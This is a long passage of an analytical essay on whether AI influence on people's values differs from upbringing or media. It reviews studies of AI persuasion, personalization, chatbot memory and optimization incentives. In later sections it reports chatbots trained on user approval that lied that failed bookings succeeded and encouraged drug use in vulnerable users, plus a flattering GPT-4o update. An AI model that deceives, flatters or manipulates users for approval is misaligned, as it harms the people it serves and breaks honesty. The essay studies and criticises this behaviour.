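The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Across people and models, conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

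A slowed-down model did no better than a well-coached human, which supports the view that AI persuades by doing more of what humans do, not by some new mechanism. But people use the unlimited version, and no human adviser can produce that much argument on demand, let alone for millions of people at once.

It is also unclear how far this applies to values. A long list of facts can change someone's view of a tax proposal, but it is harder to say which facts would make Ana care more about achievement. People get most of their values from those they know and trust, such as a mother, who has much more influence than a stranger. The canvassers and debaters were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows.

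### Whether frequent contact adds up

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

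A remainder of 1.9 points could still matter if every conversation left as much behind, but adding up the effects of single conversations again gives absurd results. If the effect faded at a steady rate over ten months, about 96% of it would survive each week, and one such conversation a week would eventually move a person by nearly 300 points on a 100-point scale. So either later conversations add much less than the first, or most of the fading happens early. Chen and colleagues' follow-up fits early fading, since over 40% of the effect had gone after five weeks. Some shifts last better. When chatbots were told to change people's moral judgments, the shifts were still present two weeks later in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), and they faded only partly or not at all in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026).

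There is little direct evidence on repeated contact. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that no studies have systematically investigated how repeated interaction affects people's reliance on language models. The studies that do involve several conversations have mixed results on whether influence grows.

In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its success rate fell by about one point with each question while theirs stayed level. The decline came mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers, and people who had seen through one such attempt agreed with Claude less often afterwards. So people can learn to discount an unreliable chatbot, at least when the questions have right answers. They can't detect the error in the same way when a chatbot overstates the importance of a career.

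*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) gives evidence for the opposite view. Over a month of repeated conversations about possible fake news, people's agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while a measure of their independent thinking stayed at about 6 to 7%. Some of the increase in agreement may have been sensible, since the AI did help people during the sessions. The agreement was also about facts rather than values.

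Two other projects are closer to everyday use. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and reported each time how much their opinion had changed. Everyone talked with an AI, so the data cannot show how opinions would have changed without one, and more than two-thirds of the people who registered did not complete all four conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked with a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It reports that this support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it, but a preference about support is much narrower than a value.

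Research on older kinds of messages gives another reason not to assume that influence grows with repeated contact. In an experiment described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Repetition increased support for climate measures among people who viewed scientific authority favorably. It reduced support among the others, who found the messages increasingly tiring to read. If frequent conversations with chatbots work the same way, heavy use would push people's views further apart and might barely change the average.

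## Whether personalization makes the difference

The climate messages persuaded one kind of reader and tired out another. A sender who could tell the two apart would have written differently to each. Many critics think this ability, personalization, sets AI apart from older influences. But the word covers at least four practices, which differ in how new they are and how well researchers have tested them.

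### Four practices with one name

Targeting means choosing an audience for a message, while tailoring means rewriting the message for one person. A recruitment agency might target every professional under 35 in Ana's town with the same advertisement for jobs in the capital. If it knows that Ana has spent six years at the same firm, it might also tailor the advertisement by sending her a version about people who stay too long in one job. Publishers have long targeted young parents with magazines, and people asking for money have long tailored their letters to the recipient.

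The other two practices need a sender that can respond. In one, the chatbot adapts during a conversation. For example, when Ana mentions her partner, it starts talking about couples who live apart during the week. The other is a relationship with memory, in which what she said in March also affects the answer she gets in June, and she may come to feel that the chatbot knows her.

People often treat these practices as one. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024), for example, puts fitting a message to "an individual or group" in a single category, in a grey area between persuasion and coercion. But evidence on whether tailored advertisements work is of little use for judging how an AI companion influences someone who has talked to it for three years.

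### The hypernudge

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung gave an influential account of how software fits a person's surroundings to them. A hypernudge is an arrangement of choices that software keeps adjusting to one person as it learns more about them, whereas a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the cake nudges every customer in the same way.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either. The hump never changes and slows everyone, including ambulances. If a driver misses a suggested turn, Google Maps suggests a new route from the car's current position. Information flows in three directions in such a system. The person's behaviour changes what they see next, the company receives data it can reuse elsewhere, and patterns across the whole population change what each person sees.

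The third flow is the hardest to find in older influences. Ana's mother could learn from raising two or three children, while an assistant that picks flats for Ana could draw on what thousands of similar people did after seeing similar flats.

Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily strong, but she bases this on how they work, not on measured effects on people's values. When a driver misses a turn, Google Maps doesn't try to change where she wants to go. Most of Yeung's examples concern what people click on, read or buy, and any change in their values would have to come more slowly, from what they see and do every day. The flat-hunting assistant is more troubling because it would help choose Ana's destination by showing her homes only in the new city.

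### Parents, confessors and tutors

Those who see AI influence as continuous with ordinary cultural influence can answer that upbringing has always been personalized. A mother who can tell when her daughter is lying, and which evenings are good for a serious talk, knows far more about her than a chatbot's year of notes would contain. A confessor hears things that the penitent tells nobody else, and fits his advice to them. Rich families hired tutors because a tutor could adapt to one child.

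Shaping values on purpose is not unusual either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) traces the view that moral education should shape what people desire back to Aristotle, and points out that many institutions still consider it their job to develop fairness and tolerance. By comparison, giving everyone the same textbook or national broadcast is historically unusual. Critics who objected to television because it treated everyone alike have little basis for objecting that chatbots treat people differently.

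The best reply is that personal influence used to reach few people, while influence that reached millions was impersonal. AI joins the two.

| | Reaches a few people | Reaches millions |
|---|---|---|
| Same message for everyone | Village sermon | Textbook, television |
| Fitted to each person | Parent, confessor, tutor | Chatbot, recommender system |

Yeung similarly notes that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a change to Facebook's software can affect millions of people at once. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) predicts that AI personas will have one-sided relationships with mass audiences simultaneously, as celebrities do with fans, and that they could influence people's life choices.

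The bottom right corner of the table was not quite empty before AI. Catholic priests, who shared a doctrine, heard the confessions of millions of people one at a time. But the seal of confession forbade them to pass on what they heard, so no bishop could compile a record of which words worked on which kind of penitent. The Church had personal fit and reach but not pooled data, and the combination of all three has no good precedent.

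### A private tutor for every citizen

The substitution test can show which part of this combination bothers us. Suppose one firm employs a private tutor for every citizen, for life. Unlike the ten thousand in the earlier example, these tutors have no script and say whatever suits the pupil. Every evening they send in their notes, and the firm tells them what has worked on similar people.

Many people would be alarmed if one firm supplied personal tutors to ten million pupils and pooled the tutors' notes. If each family hired its own tutor instead, children would get a kind of education that only the rich could once afford, and most people would be glad of it. So the personal fit alone is not the problem. If the firm employed the tutors but each tutor kept their own notes private, the firm would resemble a very large tutoring agency. One might still worry about who owned it, but it could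 not learn from ten million pupils how to influence one of them.

Personalization makes a hidden aim harder to detect. Suppose a firm that makes AI tutors wants people to work longer hours. Ana's tutor talks to her about achievement, and her sister's tutor talks about earning enough to look after their mother. Both sisters end up working more, for reasons that seem to be their own. If both tutors had made the same argument, the sisters might have noticed the firm's aim.

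Human tutors would also give Ana some protection, because someone who has taught her for 20 years will probably have grown fond of her and may take her side against head office. It is hard for a person to know someone that well without coming to care about them, or at least having to face them afterwards. A company can know her that well without caring about her or having to face her. This gives some support to the moral-status reading, that it matters whether an influence comes from a person or an AI, although con men and some parents show that people can also know someone well and care little about them.

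### What personal details add to an argument

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most quoted experiment on personalized AI persuasion. In online debates lasting about ten minutes, 900 people argued about social and political questions, such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent was given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers assigned each participant a side to argue, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

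The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal facts about the participant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
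| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically distinguishable from zero. Writers often misread the 81.2% as the gain from personalization, as *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) does. It is the gap between a personalized machine and an ordinary person, and part of it may come from the machine. To see what the facts added, we have to compare GPT-4 with itself:

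$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49$$

That is an increase of about 49%. If a participant otherwise had an even chance of ending up with higher agreement, the facts would raise that chance to about 60%. The original article called this difference statistically significant because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) gives a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and advises caution about crediting personalization for GPT-4's advantage. The result is therefore compatible with both no benefit and a doubling of the odds.

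In debates on the ten topics where people's opinions were strongest, even the personalized model no longer had a statistically clear lead over human opponents, though with so few debates this is weak evidence that the lead had disappeared. It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the personal facts it was given, because its writing was much the same with and without them on the features of style that Salvi and colleagues measured.

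*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a much larger study, gives a more precise answer. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers tried three ways of personalizing: telling the model what the person thought and why, training models on earlier conversations labelled with personal data, and having a second model use such data to pick the most promising of several replies. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

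Other changes had far larger effects than personalization. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for perhaps a twentieth of the effect.

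All the models in the study could adapt to what people said, so the result shows only that tailoring adds little to a conversation that already adapts. Someone who opposes a new tax will usually explain why within a minute or two, and after that, giving the model her age and party may add little. Adapting may still make a model more persuasive. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, although some of that gain presumably came from the extra time and the larger number of claims.

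Research on tailored messages without conversation has produced mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that in studies with 1,788 people, messages ChatGPT matched to readers' psychological profiles were more influential than others. But the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which messages GPT-4 tailored using up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a well-written generic message. The survey adds that a persuader who can personalize can always choose not to, so the best possible personalized message can't be worse than the best generic one. Null results therefore count against the methods tried so far, and better ones may exist.

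### Memory and long acquaintance

A parent's influence comes more from years of acquaintance than from any one well-chosen argument, so experiments on chatbot memory bear more directly on the objection about upbringing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly gave some of the chatbots access to earlier conversations. They also adjusted the model's internal workings directly to vary how warm and relationship-seeking its responses were.

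Participants noticed the chatbot's memory, rating it 84 out of 100 when it was on and 33 when it was off. Memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their emotional and social health, though it made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points out of 100. Warmth had larger effects. People who talked with the warmer models were sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, even though the models' initial appeal faded.

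Even people whose chatbot remembered nothing found the warmer models more personalized, by 13 points. Fortune tellers have long relied on a similar effect. A system can apparently gain some of the influence of a close acquaintance without being one, so limiting what chatbots may store would not remove that influence.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the effect of giving a model memory of its users, on questions much like Ana's. For five days in a row, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. People felt closer to the model each day, but equally so in all three groups. Personalization also did not make them accept impossible suggestions more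 often in a test of over-reliance.

There were some small differences. The rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster when their model had a memory. On the first day, people were less likely to follow advice from either personalized model than from the plain one, possibly because a stranger who seems to know you is off-putting. That explanation is weak for the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember yet, and the instructions to personalize may have been responsible instead.

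A more worrying result has little to do with personalization. After five days, participants who used the plain model or the one with memory were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Participants whose model had the questionnaire profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. If Ana stops asking her sister for advice, she misses advice that would have balanced the chatbot's.

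Studies of AI companions disagree about whether this happens in ordinary life. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 331 people who kept using chatbots, and the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. It links sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being, but such a study cannot easily show which came first. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with a companion or play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

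None of these trials lasted longer than a month. They make it less likely that a chatbot's memory of a user quickly gives it the kind of influence a parent has, but nobody has tested what happens after ten years.

### From opinions to values

Nearly all of these experiments measured political opinions or feelings about chatbots, not values.

Tailored persuasion often deliberately appeals to values the listener already has instead of trying to change them. To win support for a new railway, a campaigner might tell one person about jobs and another about visiting relatives, depending on what each cares about. So even a large effect of tailoring on opinions would be poor evidence that tailoring changes values. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that models told to recast arguments in terms of the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models given a basic instruction to persuade.

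The small effects do not rule out a change in values either. Kanwal and Tran place identity, people's lasting sense of who they are, between practical goals and values. A companion that treated Ana as the ambitious type for years might affect her identity first and her values later, and an opinion survey after one chat would not detect either change.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* comes closest to measuring values. Its 53 participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to make harsh judgments milder and mild ones harsher. On average, the mild judgments rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later, while the harsh ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. The researchers suggest that tailored arguments may explain why the changes lasted, but they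 did not compare them with untailored ones. The changed judgments also may not reflect changed values, since someone can become more forgiving of one manager and still care as much about fairness as before.

### Messages that nobody else hears

Even if personalization made messages no more persuasive, it could still hide harmful ones from the people who would report them. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues make this argument in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. All readers of a printed newspaper see the same advertisements, and the people most likely to complain about a harmful one are often not those it would harm. A teacher might report an advertisement that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies, or a financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax scheme. Online, the teacher may never see what her pupils see. If a sexist car advertisement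 reaches only people who agree with it, probably nobody will object.

Milano and colleagues call this loss of shared context epistemic fragmentation. It differs from the filter bubble, in which people see too narrow a range of views. Someone could see a wide variety of advertisements and still not know what her neighbours see, which would leave her unable to look out for them.

The argument also applies to chatbots, and may be stronger there. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* notes that a chatbot combines many sources into one account adapted to the user, which makes omissions harder to inspect than the order of search results. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a young woman describes how she researched her medication with a chatbot and later stopped taking it. Her doctor did not know how she had reached the decision, so he could not correct the argument behind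 it.

People also form new values by comparing experiences. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment, which many women experienced as a private misfortune until they talked to each other and gave it a name. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that fragmentation can block this process and keep people from making sense of important parts of their own lives. *Filter Babel* (2026) imagines the extreme case, a "crowd of one", in which AI makes each person's entertainment for them alone. Viewers could not argue with their neighbours about these stories, as Brazilian families could about last night's novela, because no one else would have seen them.

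Confession, therapy and most family conversations are private too, though anyone can read the catechism behind a confession, and children compare their parents. Chatbots are in one way easier to check. Ana can send her sister the whole conversation, and researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, which they can't do with a parent. Memory weakens this safeguard, because an auditor without Ana's history won't get the same answer she did.

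Privacy may also limit AI's influence. Paluck's Rwandan listeners heard *New Dawn* together, and it changed their personal beliefs less than their view of what people do and should do. An AI can tell Ana privately that attitudes are changing, but she can't watch her neighbours hear the same thing. If shared listening helped the drama work, personalized AI lacks one of broadcasting's advantages.

Milano and colleagues propose several remedies for advertising, from coarser targeting to an outright ban. Banning chatbots from adapting to users would remove most of what makes them useful. Another of their examples, a project by the news organization The Markup, suits chatbots better. The Markup planned to pay a representative sample of people to share what platforms showed them, and a similar panel could share its chatbot conversations. Facebook moved to shut down The Markup's project, citing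 privacy.

### Fitting the lesson to the pupil

A good teacher often personalizes her lessons, explaining fractions with football to one child and with baking to another, and nobody thinks she is manipulating them. Akbulut and colleagues list education among the benefits of personalized models, along with easier access to technology and better service for people whose values differ.

The last of these could also ease the worry about a shared direction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each user prefers, but concedes that people might then lose the common facts that public debate needs. It concludes that neither extreme is safe and recommends limited personalization with explicit requirements for diversity. In Ana's case, a model that knew how much she valued her partner might have written more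 than one paragraph about him, but it might also have told her only what she already believed.

The schoolteacher adapts her teaching to each pupil, but the syllabus is public and parents can object to it. How she uses what she knows about a pupil also matters. Suppose two tutors learn that a pupil craves approval. One praises her while she struggles with fractions and eases off as she gains confidence, and the other uses praise to keep her agreeing with him. On Klenk's account, only the second is indifferent to whether the pupil sees any reasons. Both tutors need the same facts about her, so a rule about what a chatbot may know would not distinguish between these two uses. Which tutor a chatbot resembles depends largely on what its developers trained it to achieve.

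## Whether optimization toward a goal makes the difference

Developers train most AI systems to raise a measurable score. For a recommender system, the score may be viewing time, and for a chatbot, it may be how often users give its replies a thumbs-up. Training keeps changes to the system that raise the score. If people with certain values watch more videos or give more thumbs-ups, a system can raise its score by giving more people those values, even if no one at the company wants this or knows about it. Critics often see this optimization as a bigger difference between software and a parent than how many people the software reaches or how closely it adapts to each person.

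### Side effects and incentives

In a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, the computer scientist Micah Carroll distinguishes side effects from incentivized influence. Television changed how people produce and consume information, but that was a side effect. Influence is incentivized if a system changes people because doing so raises its score.

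Suppose a chatbot dwells on Ana's career only because careers came up so often in its training text. Once the developers correct this bias, it should stay corrected. But if users who become more ambitious also give more thumbs-ups, each new round of training on this feedback will tend to bring the bias back, possibly in a form that is harder to notice. Influence that training rewards is therefore harder to remove, even if its effect on Ana is the same.

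*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines the incentive more exactly. A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every strategy that gets the best possible score makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition doesn't require anyone to intend the change. Real systems may not find such a strategy, since training often falls well short of the best possible score.

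### Predicting people and steering them

A company that predicts what people will watch can improve its predictions by learning more about them, or by getting them to behave in ways that are easier to predict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call the first learning and the second steering. They measure a firm's ability to steer people by its performative power:

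$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

Here F is the set of changes the firm could make to its software, f is one of those changes, and U is the group of users. The current data about user u are z(u), and z_f(u) is what those data would be after change f. The firm's performative power, P, is the largest average distance that any one change would move users. If the most disruptive update a platform could make would alter three users' daily viewing of political videos by 0, 10 and 20 minutes, its performative power over that viewing is 10 minutes. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the idea to traffic forecasts, where performative power is how much a service could alter traffic by changing the predictions it publishes.

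Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering people, so it may as well learn from past data. With a lot of that power, it can profit by choosing which behaviour to bring about and then predicting it. But performative power only measures how far a firm could change people's behaviour, and the firm may have no reason to do so. Ammann acknowledges that viewing times can also change while values stay the same.

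Ammann argues that the profit motive leads such firms to make people more predictable, and that this pushes people toward simpler and more uniform values. She imagines an AI assistant that gets better at predicting what its user wants for dinner by narrowing the user's tastes to burgers and fries. She also cites studies in which recommender systems favoured what was already popular.

Carroll replies that a system might do best with users whose tastes keep changing, provided they are easy to please throughout. Clickbait makes a click now more likely, but it may make a person's later behaviour harder to predict. He adds that most recommender systems pick the one item that a user is most likely to react to now, so they cannot be optimizing for a long-term change. He thinks the uniformity that Ammann describes is mostly a side effect.

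Ammann largely agreed, but said it depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimizer. Software can be short-sighted even when the company running it is not. Suppose a company tries 20 short-sighted recommender systems and keeps the one with the most users still active a year later. Although none of the systems plans ahead, the company has selected for whatever long-term effect kept those users active. Hardt and colleagues likewise count choosing a system through such trials as steering. Carroll still seems right about predictability, since a system is rewarded for making people predictable only if their predictability raises its score.

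### A two-step example

A hypothetical recommender system has two evenings to fill for a user, and its score is the sum of the user's ratings. At first, the user would rate an episode of series A at 6 out of 10 and an episode of series B at 5. But B is addictive, and after one episode of it the user would rate B at 9 and A at 4.

| First evening, second evening | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 6 + 6 | 12 |
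| A, B | 6 + 5 | 11 |
| B, A | 5 + 4 | 9 |
| B, B | 5 + 9 | 14 |

A short-sighted system shows whatever the user would rate higher that evening, so it shows A twice and scores 12. A system that plans for both evenings shows B twice and scores 14. It gives up a point on the first evening because the user will be easier to please on the second. To do this, it needs only good estimates of the four totals, not an instruction to get anyone addicted or a concept of addiction.

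More generally, suppose that changing the user costs c points on the first evening and gains g points on every later one. Over H evenings, the change pays if

$$(H - 1)\,g > c$$

In the example c is 1 and g is 3, so two evenings are enough. Even if the change lost 100 points on the first evening, a system that planned over 35 evenings or more would still gain points overall by making it.

Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, in which a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100 but, once converted, rates each later one at +100, so converting him raises his total rating from the third video on. They also prove that, in a fairly broad class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change its users whenever the changed users would give higher ratings in the long run.

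Keeping systems short-sighted would protect the user in the two-evening example, but it doesn't help when influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets clicks right away but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so a short-sighted system will show it and a far-sighted one may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

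### Which version of the user should judge

By the second evening, the user watching B is enjoying television more than before, so it isn't obvious that the system did anything wrong. Judged by the user's original tastes, two evenings of B are worth 10 and two of A are worth 12. Judged by the new tastes, two evenings of B are worth 18 and two of A are worth 8.

The same numbers could describe someone who finds jazz a little dull at first and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues observe that objectionable influence can look desirable when the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. So a system that relies only on ratings cannot distinguish an addiction from an acquired taste. They compare eight rules for scoring a system when its user's preferences can change, and find a flaw in each.

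| Whose judgment sets the score | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards turning users into people who are easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores everything the user objected to earlier |
| The user at the start | Can lock in present preferences, or make the later user miserable |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still reward harmful influence |
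| The user at each moment, with any departure from that path forbidden | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| The user now, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One chosen version of the user | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, all of whom must prefer the result to having no system | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |

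Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time resemble the first rule, because they in effect use the user's judgment at each moment. Chatbot training resembles the second, because people rate an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have flattered or misled them.

Using the user's starting preferences can also fail, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this initial ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted it to.

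In the comment to Ammann, Carroll proposes the fourth rule in the table. We would score an assistant's effect on Ana by what she would have come to care about if she had never used it. This lets her preferences develop, but the assistant gains nothing by replacing them. Carroll thinks this rule would at least keep the effects from being arbitrarily bad, but according to the paper, a system that followed it would still push Derek into poetry.

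The rule is also hard to apply. Developers would have to estimate the values Ana would have had without the assistant, because nobody can observe them. Her ambitious friends and a lifetime of advertising would have shaped those values too, so the rule protects older influences simply because they are older. It is hard to imagine what "without the system" would mean for a child who has talked to an AI companion since she learned to speak.

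Parents don't know which version of a child should judge their choices either. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help each other acceptably without answering this question, which supports the view that AI adds no new moral puzzle. But a parent doesn't have to turn the answer into a formula and pursue it as hard as possible, so a wrong answer does less damage.

### Models that learned to manipulate

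In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether such incentives affect language models in practice. They repeatedly trained models to get more approval from users. They used other language models to simulate the users, because deploying a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

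Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user seemed to want that.

In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and manipulated only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

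Two remedies had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

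The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated, so the researchers decided what the users would reward. Williams and colleagues answer that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people react similarly, which is plausible. But the models mostly exploited weaknesses that the users already had. They also learned to influence single decisions, by talking users out of a booking or into trying something harmful such as smoking. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, did not clearly make the behaviour worse, apparently because the training was unstable. The experiments therefore show that models can learn to manipulate users for approval, but not that they learn to change users' values over time.

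### The flattering update of April 2025

In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

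The update had passed its checks, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

Nobody measured whether the update changed anyone's values, and a few days of flattery probably didn't change many. But the case shows that a score can go up while the product gets worse, and that a trial using similar ratings will not reveal the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Carroll and colleagues' reasoning suggests this could help, because people may tire of flattery. But maximizing long-term satisfaction also gives a system more incentive to change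 what satisfies people.

### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, researchers gave a chatbot the goal of shifting people's moral judgments of certain acts. Five-minute conversations about each act produced shifts that were still present two weeks later. Conversations about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better, had no such effect. The chatbot had no instructions to change how much punishment people thought the acts deserved, and it did not consistently do so.

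The study is small. It began with 53 people, mostly students in Hong Kong, of whom 47 answered again after two weeks. Only 26 of those had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for a harsher one.

Because the chatbot tried to soften harsh judgments and harden mild ones, it always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. Unusually high or low ratings tend to drift back toward the middle when people answer a second time, but the researchers report further checks that rule this out as the explanation for the shift. They did not test pushing people to an extreme, which is harder than making them less sure of a strong judgment.

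The researchers suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's. Their experiment had no human persuaders, so for comparison they rely on a 2014 study in which people's conformity to others' opinions lasted no more than three days. Conforming to a group's opinion is quite different from discussing a moral question with someone for five minutes. The researchers' experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can pursue a goal its user doesn't know about. But they chose the goal, much as a church chooses a missionary's, so the influence was not incentivized in Carroll's sense.

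### What has changed in training since

Carroll's description of recommender systems as mostly short-sighted is becoming dated. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), his earlier paper, already noted a trend toward training them for long-term engagement. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions raise its score. In the paper's simulations, training for long-term engagement drove users' preferences to a single spot.

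Developers have since used the method on a large scale. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender in everyday use that learns from its real users' reactions. In online tests, this training raised the time people spent in the app by about 0.3% and their watch time by 0.6%. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a further step, a model trained to simulate the users. The model, built from 636 million recorded reactions by 2.5 million people, predicts how a given person will respond to a given item, including what comment they might write.

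Neither system necessarily plans far ahead. The simulator predicts a user's reaction to one more item, and reinforcement learning can optimize for immediate clicks as easily as for habits a year later. But a company that can simulate its users' reactions can test ways of steering them in simulation, without showing the users anything, which older systems could hardly do.

Some chatbot developers have become more careful. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict users' approval and concludes that they are unsuitable as a direct training target. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so training on predicted approval would reward flattery. The predictions are now used only as additional scores for ranking sample answers. This is weaker optimization, though it still favours answers that users are likely to approve of. Companies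 can also train against flattery directly, as Anthropic did for Claude's relationship advice.

### What happened when researchers changed the feeds

If optimized feeds strongly affected what people think, changing the feeds should change people's attitudes. Two large experiments around the 2020 US election found little sign of this. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, summarises one in which researchers replaced some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. These people spent much less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

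*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the other experiment, which studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers cut the share of some users' feeds that came from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research but could not block the results.

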